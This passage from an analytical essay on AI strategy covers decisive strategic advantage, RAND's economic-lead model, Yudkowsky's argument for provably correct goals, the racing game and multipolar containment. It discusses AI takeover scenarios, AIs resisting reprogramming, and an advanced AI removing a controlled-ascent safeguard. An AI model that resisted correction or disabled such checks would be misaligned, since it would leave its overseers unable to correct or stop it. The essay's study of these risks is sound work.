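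One reader replied that the main claim had survived, since a slow takeoff could still lead to a decisive strategic advantage. Kokotajlo agreed, but said his argument now supported nearly the opposite conclusion. If many projects contribute to progress, a strong automatic force makes it unlikely that any one of them will get far enough ahead. He still thought a lead of four months to three years would be enough. He was also still puzzled by the many rapid takeovers in history, which he would not expect from his corrected model.

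Kokotajlo and Christiano disagreed partly about who the leader was. Christiano accepted that a major world power could pull ahead technologically and eventually win a war easily, but doubted that a company could. Kokotajlo answered in the *Review* that a company could take control of the US government from inside, through lobbying and activism enhanced by its technology, instead of fighting it. He usually imagined that the company's own AIs had already taken control of the company.

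The lags between the leading companies' released models in early 2026 were much shorter than Kokotajlo's argument requires. An eight-week lead equals about a year and a half of ordinary progress if research is ten times as fast, and about fifteen years if it is a hundred times as fast. A company would have a lead close to thirty years of ordinary progress only if the gap between the companies' unreleased models were much longer.

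### Outgrowing everyone else

A country might be able to dominate by growing faster than everyone else, without keeping a long technological lead or attacking anyone. Tom Davidson explored this possibility in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025).

Two economies, like two AI projects, keep the same relative size if they grow exponentially at the same rate. But once AI and robots can do all the work, a country can spend its output on more of them, which produce more output, and growth could keep speeding up. The larger economy would then grow faster. Suppose one country starts with 60 per cent of world output and the rest of the world with 40 per cent, both on the kind of runaway curve that Bostrom's equation can produce. When the larger economy's output becomes infinite in the model, the smaller one's has only tripled.

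The leader has to start with more than half of world output, because the remaining countries can trade with one another and grow as a single economy. The United States produces about a quarter. Davidson points out that Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and estimates that a similar rise would raise the US share to about 70 per cent.

Davidson's main reason for doubt is that countries behind the frontier can grow quickly by adopting technology that others had to invent, as Japan and China did in the twentieth century. American companies would also compete to sell their AI abroad. An American AI might show German workers how to build robots in German factories, and those robots would then build more robots there. To prevent this, the US government would have to block many profitable sales and accept slower growth for a while.

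Davidson concluded that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. In the version he thought most likely, the United States and its allies, which together already produce more than half of world output, would use export controls to outgrow authoritarian countries. A small group that seized power in a coup might also make the effort.

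A single company would find it much harder to outgrow the rest of the world. Davidson imagined one with a monopoly on advanced AI and $1 trillion of factories, robots and other physical capital, against about $400 trillion in the rest of the world. If it had nine months before a rival caught up, its capital would have to double every month, reaching $512 trillion. He expected doubling to take about a year at first, so he thought the company probably wouldn't succeed. In the online discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, he accepted that the nine months should start later, because the company would have much better AI by the end of a software explosion. He then found success more plausible but still thought it unlikely.

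Another participant in that discussion thought the company would use those months to hold its rivals back. It might sabotage them, or persuade the government to pool all the country's AI chips in one national project that the company's leaders would run.

### RAND's model of a growing lead

*Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report by Tobias Sytsma (2026), presents a mathematical model of how such a lead could grow. It defines a *decisive economic advantage* as a state of competition in which a lead reinforces itself, so that the follower cannot catch up in any useful amount of time without a large outside shock.

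The model has two blocs, a leader and a follower, and follows the gaps between them in the quality of their AI technology, how widely they deploy it, and how much hardware they have to run it. It measures each gap as the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two blocs. A gap of 0 means they are equal, 0.7 means the leader is about twice as far along, and 4.6 means about a hundred times. The technology gap changes according to this equation:

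dΔx/dt = φ + λₓΔx + βΔz̄

- Δx is the technology gap, and dΔx/dt is the speed at which it grows, per year.
- φ is the leader's head start, an extra rate of progress that lasts for a limited time and has causes outside the model.
- λₓ is the self-feedback term, the effect of the existing technology gap on its own growth.
- β is the strength of learning by doing, meaning how much a bloc improves its AI by using it.
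- Δz̄ is the effective deployment gap. It equals the deployment gap or the hardware gap, whichever is smaller, because a bloc learns only from AI that it has the hardware to run.

After the head start has faded, φ is zero. If we also leave out learning by doing, the equation becomes dΔx/dt = λₓΔx, whose solution is Δx(t) = Δx(0)e^(λₓt). The sign of λₓ then determines whether the gap grows or shrinks. If it is negative, copying and catch-up research close the gap faster than the leader can extend it. With λₓ = −0.14, the gap halves every five years, so a leader with technology four times as good is only twice as good after five years and 1.4 times as good after ten.

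A positive λₓ means that better AI helps the leader improve its AI faster than the follower can copy it. With λₓ = +0.14, the logarithm of the ratio between the leader's AI and the follower's doubles every five years, so the ratio itself is squared. A leader that starts out twice as good is four times as good after five years and sixteen times as good after ten. If λₓ is zero, the ratio doesn't change.

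Learning by doing can let the leader pull away even if λₓ is negative. Better technology leads to wider deployment, with a strength that Sytsma calls ρ, and wider deployment improves the technology. The deployment gap has a self-feedback term, λ_z, which is always negative in the simulations. If both blocs have plenty of hardware, a lead grows when βρ > λₓλ_z. For example, if both feedback terms are −0.2 and both β and ρ are 0.9, the lead grows because βρ is 0.81 and λₓλ_z is 0.04.

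A hardware shortage can help the leader pull away instead of letting the follower catch up, because the leader has more income to reinvest. It buys more chips and data centres, runs more AI, and learns more from running it, which raises its income again.

### What the simulations found

Nobody knows the right values for most of these terms, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The runs covered head starts of four lengths. Investment responded quickly to differences in productivity in half of the runs and slowly in the other half. The table gives the share of runs in which the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years.

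| Length of head start | 100-fold gap, fast investment | 100-fold gap, slow investment |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 45.8% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | 52.8% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | 56.6% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | 62.0% | 58.4% |

In every row, 20 to 24 per cent of the runs converged, meaning the follower tended to catch up. In the remaining runs, the gap tended to grow but did not reach 100-fold in time. After 20 years, the leader's income in those runs averaged only about 30 per cent more than the follower's.

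A longer head start made an extreme gap more likely but had little effect on the share of runs that converged. Convergence depends less on the size of the lead than on whether the feedback makes it grow or shrink. Some head starts were also very large, since at the top of the range, two years of extra progress would put the leader about seven times ahead in technology, deployment or hardware.

Of the 2,024 runs that reached a 100-fold gap, 1,942 (96 per cent) had self-reinforcing AI progress, meaning a positive λₓ. Reinvestment in hardware drove another 80, and learning from deployment drove the remaining two. When the leader started with plenty of hardware, growing deployment usually used it up, and reinvestment then became the main driver.

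Even when progress was self-reinforcing, the leader took about ten years on average to reach a 100-fold gap, and longer when it wasn't. Under Bostrom's definitions, a ten-year takeoff would be at the border between moderate and slow. An economic lead growing at that pace would leave governments years to respond.

Sytsma also tested what the follower could do once the leader's income was five times its own. "Full-stack denial" made it harder for the leader to get advanced chips, expand its hardware and learn from deployment. The strong version averted 11.5 per cent of the 100-fold gaps in which AI progress was self-reinforcing, and 92.8 per cent of those in which it was not. "Ecosystem containment", which used measures such as technical standards and procurement rules to limit the leader's sales in other countries, averted 0.8 per cent of the self-reinforcing cases and 19.3 per cent of the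 others. Strong denial averted more of the self-reinforcing cases, about a quarter, if it began while the gap was still small.

The contrast is partly a result of the test's design. Strong denial lowers λₓ by 0.06, so it can make λₓ negative only if λₓ started below 0.06. A leader with λₓ at 0.3 would still have 0.24, and its lead would keep growing. Denial that slowed the leader's research more would presumably have worked more often. The figure of 92.8 per cent also comes from only about eighty runs. A follower can deny the leader chips only if it controls something the leader needs to make them.

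### The assumption behind the percentages

The main results depend heavily on the range chosen for λₓ. Sytsma drew it uniformly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about 62 per cent of the runs had self-reinforcing progress built in. In the model, any positive λₓ makes the gap grow, so all the runs that converged must have come from the other 38 per cent, more than half of which converged.

The percentages are therefore not probabilities of real-world outcomes, and it is fairer to read the two kinds of run separately. About 78 per cent of runs with self-reinforcing progress reached a 100-fold gap, compared with about 5.5 per cent of runs without it. Someone who accepted the rest of the model but gave self-reinforcing progress a 20 per cent chance would expect a 100-fold gap about 20 per cent of the time, compared with about half the time in the simulations.

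The lower limit of −0.30 comes from studies of how quickly research loses its value as others catch up. No historical evidence exists for the upper limit, so Sytsma calculated it from several assumptions:

λₓ ≈ θs(m − 1) × 1.4 = 0.25 × 0.5 × 3 × 1.4 ≈ 0.53

The 1.4 is the current yearly growth rate of AI software on the log scale, or a doubling every six months. Automated research multiplies that rate by m, which is 4 here. Only half of software progress counts towards the general quality of technology (s = 0.5), and only a quarter of the speed-up remains as a lasting gap after rivals have copied what they can (θ = 0.25).

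The weakest assumption is θ, because the size of the lasting gap is what people disagree about. If only a twentieth of the speed-up lasted, the limit would be about 0.1. With the other assumptions unchanged, METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has doubled would put m at about 2 and the result at 0.18. If competitors had sped up as well, the result would be even lower.

The calculation also has a problem with units. It gives the speed at which the gap would grow, about half a unit a year on the log scale, but the model multiplies λₓ by the gap. That speed matches λₓ only when the gap equals 1, meaning the leader's technology is about 2.7 times as good as the follower's.

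Some other simplifications also favour runaway leads. The model assumes that AI can replace human labour completely, although Sytsma shows that a decisive economic advantage is still possible when this assumption is relaxed. The model also keeps λₓ constant however large the gap becomes. In reality, a follower that is far behind has more to copy. If catching up gets easier as the gap widens, a runaway lead could become a large but stable one.

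### Economic dominance without control

Sytsma says that a decisive economic advantage does not imply the power to coerce others, and leaves open whether it would lead to military or political dominance. In the discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, Sam Winter-Levy used North Korea, whose economy is about a thousandth the size of America's, to illustrate his point about nuclear deterrence. That gap is ten times the one in the RAND simulations. Davidson replied that such a large economic lead would bring a technological lead, which would eventually let the leader disarm a nuclear opponent. He acknowledged that this was more speculative.

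The RAND model also has only two blocs and no alliances, so a follower that is falling behind cannot join forces with a third country, and the leader cannot lose an ally. The leader also cannot lose control of its AI, because AI in the model always does what its operators intend. The simulations would therefore count a bloc as the winner even if its AI turned against it at the height of its economic power.

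Finally, one bloc could dominate without any single project dominating. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are all American, and their best released models were nearly level in early 2026. If the United States pulled a hundredfold ahead of the rest of the world, those three companies could still be as close to one another as they are now.

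## Why a single winner would make a guaranteed goal system necessary and sufficient

The last step of the case for building first assumes that the first superintelligence becomes a singleton, and makes two claims. The necessity claim is that its makers need a guarantee that its goals are right. The sufficiency claim is that one system with that guarantee is enough, because it can stop anyone from building a dangerous one later.

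Yudkowsky believed both claims, but he came to demand proof gradually. In his 2001 treatise, he mostly called for a design that could survive its makers' mistakes. By the mid-2000s, he was looking for mathematical proof.

### Why nobody could correct it later

Bostrom writes in the preface to *Superintelligence* that humanity will probably get only one chance, because an unfriendly superintelligence would stop people from replacing it or changing its goals. Even without malice, an AI that wants to make paperclips has a reason to resist reprogramming, because it can predict that a version of itself with other goals would make fewer of them. Yudkowsky makes the same point about people in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2006, published as a book chapter in 2008). He would refuse a pill that made him enjoy murder, because he currently does not want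 anyone to die.

An AI with good goals would protect them for the same reason, so success would be as permanent as failure. Engineers usually learn what works by building several versions and seeing which fail, but *AI Risk and Opportunity*, a series of posts on AI strategy, points out that nobody can try several intelligence explosions and keep the best one.

This would matter less if most goals were harmless. Bostrom thinks almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, which he calls the orthogonality thesis. Yudkowsky pictures human minds as a tiny dot on a map of possible minds, where two AI designs might have less in common with each other than a person has with a petunia. An AI with a nonhuman mind could be dangerous without hating anyone, since people are made of atoms it could use for something else. The economist Bryan Caplan, who is sceptical of Yudkowsky's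 wider case, agrees that AIs are not "automatically nice".

We can't infer how likely a disaster is from the size of the range of possible minds, because engineers do not pick minds at random. Hardly any arrangement of a Toyota Corolla's atoms would make a working car, yet Toyota reliably builds working Corollas. Yudkowsky himself uses this example to show that producing such a rare arrangement takes a powerful and well-aimed design process. He feared that AI developers would wrongly believe they had such a process.

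Tests might not reveal the mistake. In the 2013 conversation that Open Philanthropy published, Yudkowsky imagined an AI whose goal is to produce smiles. As long as it can do this only by making people happy, it does so and passes ten thousand tests. Once it is powerful enough to cover everything in smiley faces, it does that instead.

Two machine learning researchers in the conversation, Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei, found this AI implausible. Amodei, who later became Anthropic's chief executive, thought it strange that a system with a detailed model of what makes people smile would have such a brittle goal. Steinhardt argued that the world changes constantly, so a system that could not cope with change would break down long before it became superintelligent. Yudkowsky replied that his AI fully understood the difference between happiness and a smile, and that its programmers had misunderstood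 its goal.

He also distinguished mistaken beliefs from mistaken goals. A false belief leads to failed predictions, so a learning system can notice and correct it. If 10 per cent of an AI's goals are wrong, "reality doesn't bite back". No prediction fails, and the other 90 per cent give the AI no reason to correct the error.

This is a good reason to think that an AI can be highly competent and still have bad goals, but a weaker reason to dismiss testing. An AI that really wanted people to be happy would also pass all ten thousand tests, and we could learn only from experience with a training method which kind of AI it tends to produce.

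### A million rewrites

Good goals also have to last. Yudkowsky expected an AI to rewrite its own code many times on the way to superintelligence, and he regarded every rewrite as a potentially critical failure. If each one has an independent chance *p* of corrupting the goals, the chance that they survive *N* rewrites is

(1 − p)^N ≈ e^(−pN)

If each rewrite has a one-in-a-million chance of error (p), then after a million rewrites (N), pN is 1 and the goals have only a 37 per cent chance of surviving.

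| Chance of error per rewrite | 10,000 rewrites | 1 million rewrites | 100 million rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 99% | 37% | practically zero |
| 1 in 100 million | 99.99% | 99% | 37% |
| 1 in 10 billion | 99.9999% | 99.99% | 99% |

To meet Yudkowsky's target of 99.99999 per cent over a million rewrites, the error rate for each rewrite could be no more than about one in ten trillion, which nobody could confirm by testing. He also thought the tests would be unrepresentative, because a superintelligence would face conditions that its makers had never been able to test. After 1,000 good draws from a barrel, he was happy to trust the next draw, but only if it came from the same barrel.

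In a proof, risks do not multiply this way. In a 2005 mailing-list comment included in MIRI's *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (2013), Yudkowsky wrote that a proof of ten thousand steps is as reliable as a proof of ten, as long as the axioms are consistent. In the 2006 chapter, he used chip design as his model. A manufacturer cannot patch a chip with 155 million transistors after selling it, so engineers prove parts of the design correct beforehand. A person chooses the intermediate steps, a complex program finds a formal proof of each, and a simple program checks the proofs.

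Yudkowsky hoped that an AI could do all of this for its own rewrites, adopting a new version of itself only after proving that it would keep the same goals and apply the same test to its own successors. If the first version is sound, and every sound version produces only sound successors, then the millionth version is sound too. The makers could still be wrong about the axioms or about what "sound" means, but that risk would not grow with the number of rewrites.

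This plan faces a logical obstacle. By Löb's theorem, a consistent formal system of the usual kind cannot prove that everything it proves is true. An AI that reasons in such a system therefore cannot trust a successor just because the successor uses the same system. MIRI spent years looking for a way around this problem.

The plan required only limited proofs. Yudkowsky wanted theorems about the AI's reasoning, and accepted that it would have to deal with the outside world by estimating probabilities. He was fairly comfortable with using ordinary machine learning for a part that only recognises objects, for example, but not for parts that choose actions or edit code. MIRI suggested that verifying the top layer of control might be enough.

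The 37 per cent figure depends on the errors being independent, equally likely each time and permanent. If the first rewrite had a 1 per cent chance of error and the chance halved with each later rewrite, the goals would have about a 98 per cent chance of surviving any number of rewrites. The AI could also store three copies of its goals and, after each rewrite, restore any copy that disagreed with the other two. If each copy had an independent one-in-a-million chance of corruption at each rewrite, the chance of losing two at once would be about three in a trillion. The goals would then have a 99.9997 per cent chance of surviving a million rewrites.

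Yudkowsky wrote in 2001 that Friendliness should be able to survive flipped bits in memory and any number of programming errors. But backup copies of an AI's goals cannot correct a mistake that is in all of them from the start. They also do not help if a rewrite leaves the stored goals untouched but changes how the AI interprets them.

### Why one correct AI might be enough

Yudkowsky classified strategies for reducing AI risk by how many people have to cooperate. A *local* strategy needs only one group with enough talent and money. A *majoritarian* strategy needs most of a large group, such as a legislature or the whole field of AI research. A *unanimous* strategy fails if a single person or small group defects. Which kind could work depends on what a single AI can do.

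| What an unfriendly AI can do | What Friendly AI can do | What safety requires |
|---|---|---|
| The first AI cannot cause a catastrophe by itself | A majority of Friendly AIs can protect people from a few unfriendly ones | Most AIs are Friendly (majoritarian) |
| The first AI cannot cause a catastrophe by itself | One Friendly AI, working with human institutions, can hold off any number of unfriendly ones | Someone builds a Friendly AI (easy local) |
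| The first AI past some threshold can destroy humanity | The first AI past that threshold can prevent or defeat all hostile AIs | The first AI is Friendly (difficult local) |
| A single AI can destroy humanity whatever Friendly AIs do | No AI can stop people from building more AIs | Every AI is Friendly (unanimous) |

As he had in 2001, Yudkowsky planned mainly for a sudden jump in intelligence, which would create the difficult local case. If no jump came, the technical work would still help people make most AIs Friendly, but a plan that relied on slow growth would fail catastrophically if a jump did come.

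A local strategy was also more practical. Yudkowsky observed that raising $100 million is hard but vastly easier than pushing through a global political change. In 2001 he had rejected "relinquishment", or giving up the technology altogether, because no "we" existed that could decide this for the whole world. Under a ban, only the countries and groups that ignored it would develop AI, and as computers got cheaper, even a lone hacker might eventually build an AI. A team that already had a correct superintelligence would not have to persuade any of these people.

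A singleton with the right goals would also remove the need to be lucky with each new superintelligence, because it could stop the series after the first. Yudkowsky compared creating one superintelligence after another to turning over a deck of cards, in which the ace of spades is bound to come up eventually. If each new superintelligence had a 1 per cent chance of being a ruthless aggressor, the chance of at least one aggressor among the first hundred would be 63 per cent. AIs that deliberately limited their own capabilities would not help if they were too weak to stop the others.

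For this to work, the AI must be willing to use its power. Yudkowsky expected a Friendly AI to use it, but in 2001 he left the decision to the AI. If it became convinced that nobody should trust any single entity with so much power, it would leave humanity divided into several independent civilisations. Someone in one of them might then build an unfriendly AI. Presumably a Friendly AI would take that risk only if it judged it to be small, so the sufficiency claim relies on the AI's judgement as well as its goals.

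The AI would also face moral questions that its makers had never considered or had answered wrongly. Yudkowsky thought it more important to build an AI that could learn what is good and wanted to learn it than to write a complete moral code in advance, because such an AI could fix mistakes in the moral views its programmers gave it. Its makers would then have less to get right at the start. However, "wants to learn what is good" is much harder to turn into a theorem than a list of forbidden actions.

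### Correct goals without a proof

Under a singleton, the future depends on whether the singleton's goals are right. A team that got the goals right by luck would do just as well as one that had proved them right. Proof still matters because the team has to decide whether to switch the AI on.

A team's best decision can be to launch its AI without a guaranteed goal system. Suppose the team thinks its AI has a 60 per cent chance of having the right goals, and that several more years of work would raise that to 99 per cent. If no one else is close, it should wait. But suppose a careless rival might finish in the meantime, with an AI that has only a 10 per cent chance of having the right goals. Waiting then improves the odds that the first AI has the right goals only if the team has more than about a 56 per cent chance of still finishing first.

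A proof also covers only what the theorem states, as MIRI illustrated with examples from cryptography. In 1979 Michael Rabin proved that anyone who could break his encryption system could also find the factors of a very large number, which mathematicians believe is too hard to do in practice. Ron Rivest soon pointed out that an attacker who tricked a user into decrypting a chosen message would find the system much easier to break. The theorem was true but did not cover this attack. Other attackers have worked out secrets from a computer's power consumption, which security proofs usually ignore.

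Some proofs are wrong. In 2007 a group of cryptographers gave a four-page security proof for a new digital signature system, and two years later other researchers showed that the system was easy to break. *The Existential Risk of Math Errors* argues that the chance of such errors limits how confident anyone can be in a conclusion that rests on a proof. If one proof in a thousand contained a serious mistake, a proof alone could not justify 99.99999 per cent confidence. Checking each step by computer, as chip designers do, makes such mistakes much rarer, but it cannot show that the theorem is the right one to prove.

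Yudkowsky called building the wrong thing a philosophical failure, in which the AI can work as its makers intended and still not benefit anyone. Proofs mainly protect against technical failure, in which the AI does not work as its makers think it does. MIRI accepted this, and thought that specifying friendliness was much harder than specifying security because it takes a lot of philosophy, which people are notoriously bad at.

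It still concluded that a design with a proof might work, but "If we don't prove it correct, it definitely won't work." The cryptographic examples do not support "definitely", because some of the most widely used ciphers have held up for decades without a proof of security. People could not replace a singleton as they can a broken cipher. That is a good reason to want more evidence for an AI than for a cipher, but it does not show that an unproved AI is bound to fail.

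Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, thought it unlikely that any method could guarantee that an advanced AI would be friendly, and looked for ways to improve the odds instead. If no method can guarantee friendliness, creating the first singleton will be a gamble with no second try, and whether to take it depends on the alternatives.

Bostrom's standard is less strict than MIRI's. He argues in chapter 13 of *Superintelligence* that the first superintelligence does not need a perfect design, because one that was basically sound would notice its remaining flaws and repair them. Its makers would then not have to get its goals exactly right, but they would still need strong evidence that the goals were close enough.

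A superintelligence might also let people correct it. Yudkowsky's 2001 design included a safeguard called *controlled ascent*. The AI counts the improvements it has made since its programmers last checked it. At 50,000, it stops improving itself and calls them, and if the count still rises to 51,000, it goes into stasis until they arrive. At a normal rate of 1,000 improvements a day, the AI could improve unsupervised for fifty days before the first alarm. The programmers can impose this safeguard on a simple AI, but a more advanced one would notice it and could remove it, so the AI would have to agree with the reason for stopping, which is that it may have flaws it cannot see.

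Yudkowsky and others at MIRI later recommended research on AI that falls back on safe behaviour even if its goals are wrong, according to the encyclopedia entry *Eliezer Yudkowsky*. If someone could build a superintelligence like this, the original claim that guaranteed goals are necessary would fail, because people would get a second chance to correct the goals. But the AI's willingness to accept correction would have to survive each time it rewrote itself. Since resisting correction helps an AI achieve almost any goal, developers could not expect this willingness to appear on its own, and they would want something close to a guarantee of it. That would probably still be easier than guaranteeing that the AI's goals are good for humanity, since developers would not have to define what is good first.

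### The careful project has to finish first

A perfect method for building Friendly AI is no use if someone else builds an unfriendly singleton first. *SIAI critique*, which criticises the Singularity Institute's approach, argues that individual researchers will have the breakthrough ideas, but wealthy organisations will get hold of them and run the most powerful AIs on computers costing billions. It therefore calls for government regulation.

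In 2001 Yudkowsky thought that making an AI Friendly would take at most about a tenth as much effort as the rest of the work, so rivals would gain less from skipping it than from having better researchers or more money. He made an exception for a world with so much computing power that a project could produce AI by brute-force evolution. Friendliness would then take up most of the programmers' time, and a project that ignored it would win. In that case he thought humanity might survive ten leading projects, but not a hundred.

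*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this problem as a game. Each of *n* teams has a random skill level between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of skill minus safety finishes first. Its AI then succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams.

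Suppose no team knows anyone's skill, including its own, and all of them choose the same safety level. If one team then lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth *se* more to the team than letting a rival win, so it gains εse/μ. It also has a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and its AI would now be more likely to cause a disaster, which costs it ε/n. In equilibrium, the gain equals the loss:

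s = μ/(en)

If this exceeds 1, the teams choose complete safety. The chance of disaster is 1 − s, so it grows with the number of teams and with enmity. It shrinks as μ grows, because skill then matters more than cutting corners. The table shows the chance of disaster when μ is 1, calculated with the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues. At that value, a team can gain as much by dropping all precautions as by having the highest possible skill instead of the lowest.

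| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows only its own skill | Everyone knows every team's skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

The race is more dangerous when teams know how capable they and their rivals are. A team that knows it is weak has more reason to skimp on safety, and so does a leader that can see a rival close behind.

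The model also gives the chance that a team that refuses to cut corners will win. If two teams have enmity at 1 and know nothing about each other's skill, both choose a safety level of 0.5 in equilibrium. If one of them instead insists on complete safety and the other stays at 0.5, the careful team wins only if its skill is higher by more than half of the whole range, which has a one in eight chance of happening. Against four rivals that stay at their equilibrium level of 0.2, the careful team's chance of winning is about one in 16,000.

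These odds depend on how much time a project can save by being careless. If μ is 10 instead of 1, even ten bitter rivals all choose complete safety when nobody knows how skilled anyone is. Yudkowsky's 2001 estimate was closer to the case where μ is 10. But by 2013 Muehlhauser thought the fastest route to general AI was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms". In his view, a project that cared about safety would need a very different design from the start. Safety would then take up far more than a tenth of a project's effort, and the careful project would need a much larger lead.

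The model assumes that every team knows how much risk it is taking, but real teams may underestimate the risk and cut more corners. It also assumes that any team can make its system completely safe if it accepts the delay. Armstrong and colleagues recommended that teams merge, share their technology or agree on common aims, and a careful project that sets out to win alone does none of these.

### From building first to not building at all

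In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that if any group builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods, everyone will die, and they want an international agreement to stop all such projects.

They still hold most of the premises behind the necessity claim. They expect a superintelligence to be powerful enough to defeat humanity, think it would probably have goals nobody intended, and do not believe people would get a second chance. But they no longer think a careful team could get the goals right in time. Developers now train huge neural networks instead of designing each part, and nobody understands in detail how the trained networks work. In 2006 Yudkowsky described something similar as one path to catastrophe, in which researchers who don't understand the whole system keep adding algorithms that work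 and believe, with no good reason, that the AI will be friendly.

If safety requires a guarantee and nobody can provide one, the careful team has no reason to hurry, because its superintelligence would be about as deadly as anyone else's. In the race model, every team's safety level would be close to zero whatever precautions it took, so winning would be worth almost nothing. Teams would keep racing only if they disagreed about the danger.

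When Yudkowsky gave up on building AI first, he also gave up a local strategy for a political one, although he had written in 2006 that halting a technology tends to require a unanimous strategy, which he considered impossible. A ban looks less hopeless now than it did in 2001, when he was worried about lone hackers, because training the most capable models takes enormous data centres and specialised chips. The governments that control the supply of chips could enforce a ban on most of the others, which would make it a majoritarian strategy. Enforcement would be harder if better algorithms let people build dangerous AI with much less hardware.

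A ban would probably only delay superintelligence, since Yudkowsky did not find it plausible that humanity could continue indefinitely without creating a mind smarter than any human. In 2006 he considered enhancing human intelligence first and leaving the enhanced people to build Friendly AI, but he decided against relying on this because he expected AI to arrive too soon. A long enough ban would remove that objection, and the people who eventually built a superintelligence might be better able to prove that its goals were right.

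## How several comparable AIs undo both halves of the argument

Suppose ten organisations each run an AI of roughly equal power, and each AI has a 5 per cent chance of a serious failure, in which it pursues goals its owners never intended. If the failures are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 per cent. If one organisation then does what Yudkowsky wanted and proves that its own AI is safe, the chance that at least one of the other nine fails is still 1 − 0.95^9, or about 37 per cent.

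If the world had a single dominant AI with the same 5 per cent risk, the same proof would remove all of it. Among ten equals, it lowers the total risk only from 40 per cent to about 37, because the other nine systems are as risky as before and the one proved safe isn't powerful enough to stop them. The sufficiency claim therefore fails, since somebody would have to prove nine of the ten systems safe to bring the total down to the singleton's original 5 per cent.

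If each system's risk fell from 5 to 4.5 per cent, the total risk would also be 37 per cent. A modest safety technique that all ten organisations adopt therefore reduces the total risk about as much as a perfect safety proof that only one of them has.

### What happens after a failure

The necessity claim fails for a different reason. A singleton's makers need a guarantee because nobody could correct their mistake. When one of ten comparable AIs fails, nine others and their owners are still there to notice it, cut off its computers and replace it. If they contain a failure with probability *c*, each system has a 0.05(1 − c) chance of an uncontained failure, and for ten independent systems

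chance of at least one uncontained failure = 1 − (1 − 0.05(1 − c))^10

| Chance of containing each failure | Ten unproved systems | One of the ten proved safe |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40% | 37% |
| 50% | 22% | 20% |
| 90% | 4.9% | 4.4% |
| 99% | 0.5% | 0.45% |

An unproved singleton would have a 5 per cent risk whatever the containment rate, so ten systems that are each as likely to fail are safer than one only if the world contains about nine failures in ten. With no containment, having more AIs strengthens the necessity claim, because keeping the total risk to 1 per cent would allow each of the ten only a 0.1 per cent chance of failing, compared with 1 per cent for a singleton. With 99 per cent containment, each of the ten could have a 10 per cent chance of failing for the same total risk, and developers might check that standard by ordinary testing.

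One reason to expect containment to work is that resisting a takeover is usually easier than carrying one out. Wu (2022), in the student dissertation *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, points out that rivals need only enough power to block whoever tries to rule, not enough to rule themselves. They would also have some time to respond, as there was between the discovery of nuclear fission in 1938 and the first bomb in 1945. Wu adds that an AI might stop another from exterminating humanity if it expected the extermination to help its rival more than itself. This protection would be limited, since an AI that keeps people alive to frustrate a competitor has no particular reason to let them decide anything. In Wu's worst case, the AIs share power and enslave everyone else.

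Takahashi (2023) argues in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* that many prediction problems become exponentially harder as they get larger, so a small advantage in computing power adds very little foresight. If looking one move further ahead doubles the work, an AI with a thousand times its rival's computing power sees only about ten moves further. This makes it hard for a faulty AI to outwit the others, or for them to outwit it. Nine systems working together, with nine times the faulty AI's computing power, would see only about three moves further, so they would have to rely on more practical advantages, such as controlling most of the chips and power stations.

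Containment also protects less well against some kinds of failure than others. As Sotala argued about engineered plagues, an AI can do catastrophic damage without being able to defeat its rivals. Nine healthy systems might win the conflict after millions of people had died.

People might also be unable to switch off a faulty system. Takahashi describes an "ecosystem" of interdependent AIs that people can no longer shut down because so much of daily life relies on them, as it does on the internet and power grids. Replacing one system among ten is easiest while somebody keeps spare capacity and the other nine can take over its work.

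### Hanson's and Drexler's worlds

*Superintelligence 17*, another of Katja Grace's reading guides, describes Robin Hanson as perhaps the loudest proponent of the view that a multipolar outcome is more likely than a singleton. He expects progress to come from a whole economy instead of one project. If it does, any one AI will depend on many suppliers, who could stop dealing with it if it misbehaved.

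Even if every AI did exactly what its owner wanted, life in such a world could still be hard for people who depend on wages. Grace's guide summarises what Bostrom expects if machines become cheap substitutes for human labour and governments protect property but regulate little. Wages fall to about the cost of running the equivalent machine, which may be less than a person needs to survive. Owners of capital receive nearly all the income and become very rich, while everyone else depends on charity or redistribution.

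Eric Drexler gives the most developed positive picture in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He questions the idea that advanced AI has to be a single agent with goals for the world. He expects a collection of AI services, each doing a limited job, to grow until together they can do practically everything, including developing new services.

Translation shows how a system can know a great deal and still have a narrow task. A superb translator needs to understand chemistry, history and human motives, but it only has to turn one text into another, and its developers can test how well it does this. They also build and update it themselves. In the world Drexler describes, AI tools speed up every part of AI research, so AI improves very quickly without needing a powerful agent that rewrites itself. Yudkowsky's worry about whether an AI's goals would survive a million rewrites would then apply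 to far fewer systems.

Drexler also distinguishes "supercapabilities" from "superpowers". An AI with supercapabilities is enormously capable by present standards. To have a superpower in Bostrom's sense, it must far exceed the combined ability of everyone else at something strategically important, such as hacking. If ten organisations have comparably brilliant hacking AIs, none of those AIs has that superpower.

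He does expect somebody to build dangerous agents eventually, and argues that a well-prepared world could live with them, even if they were superintelligent and did not share human values. The preparation would have four parts:

- AI systems compete in simulations, some inventing attacks and others defences, under physical assumptions that favour the attackers.
- Governments or other institutions deploy the successful defences, with a generous safety margin, before the dangerous agents exist.
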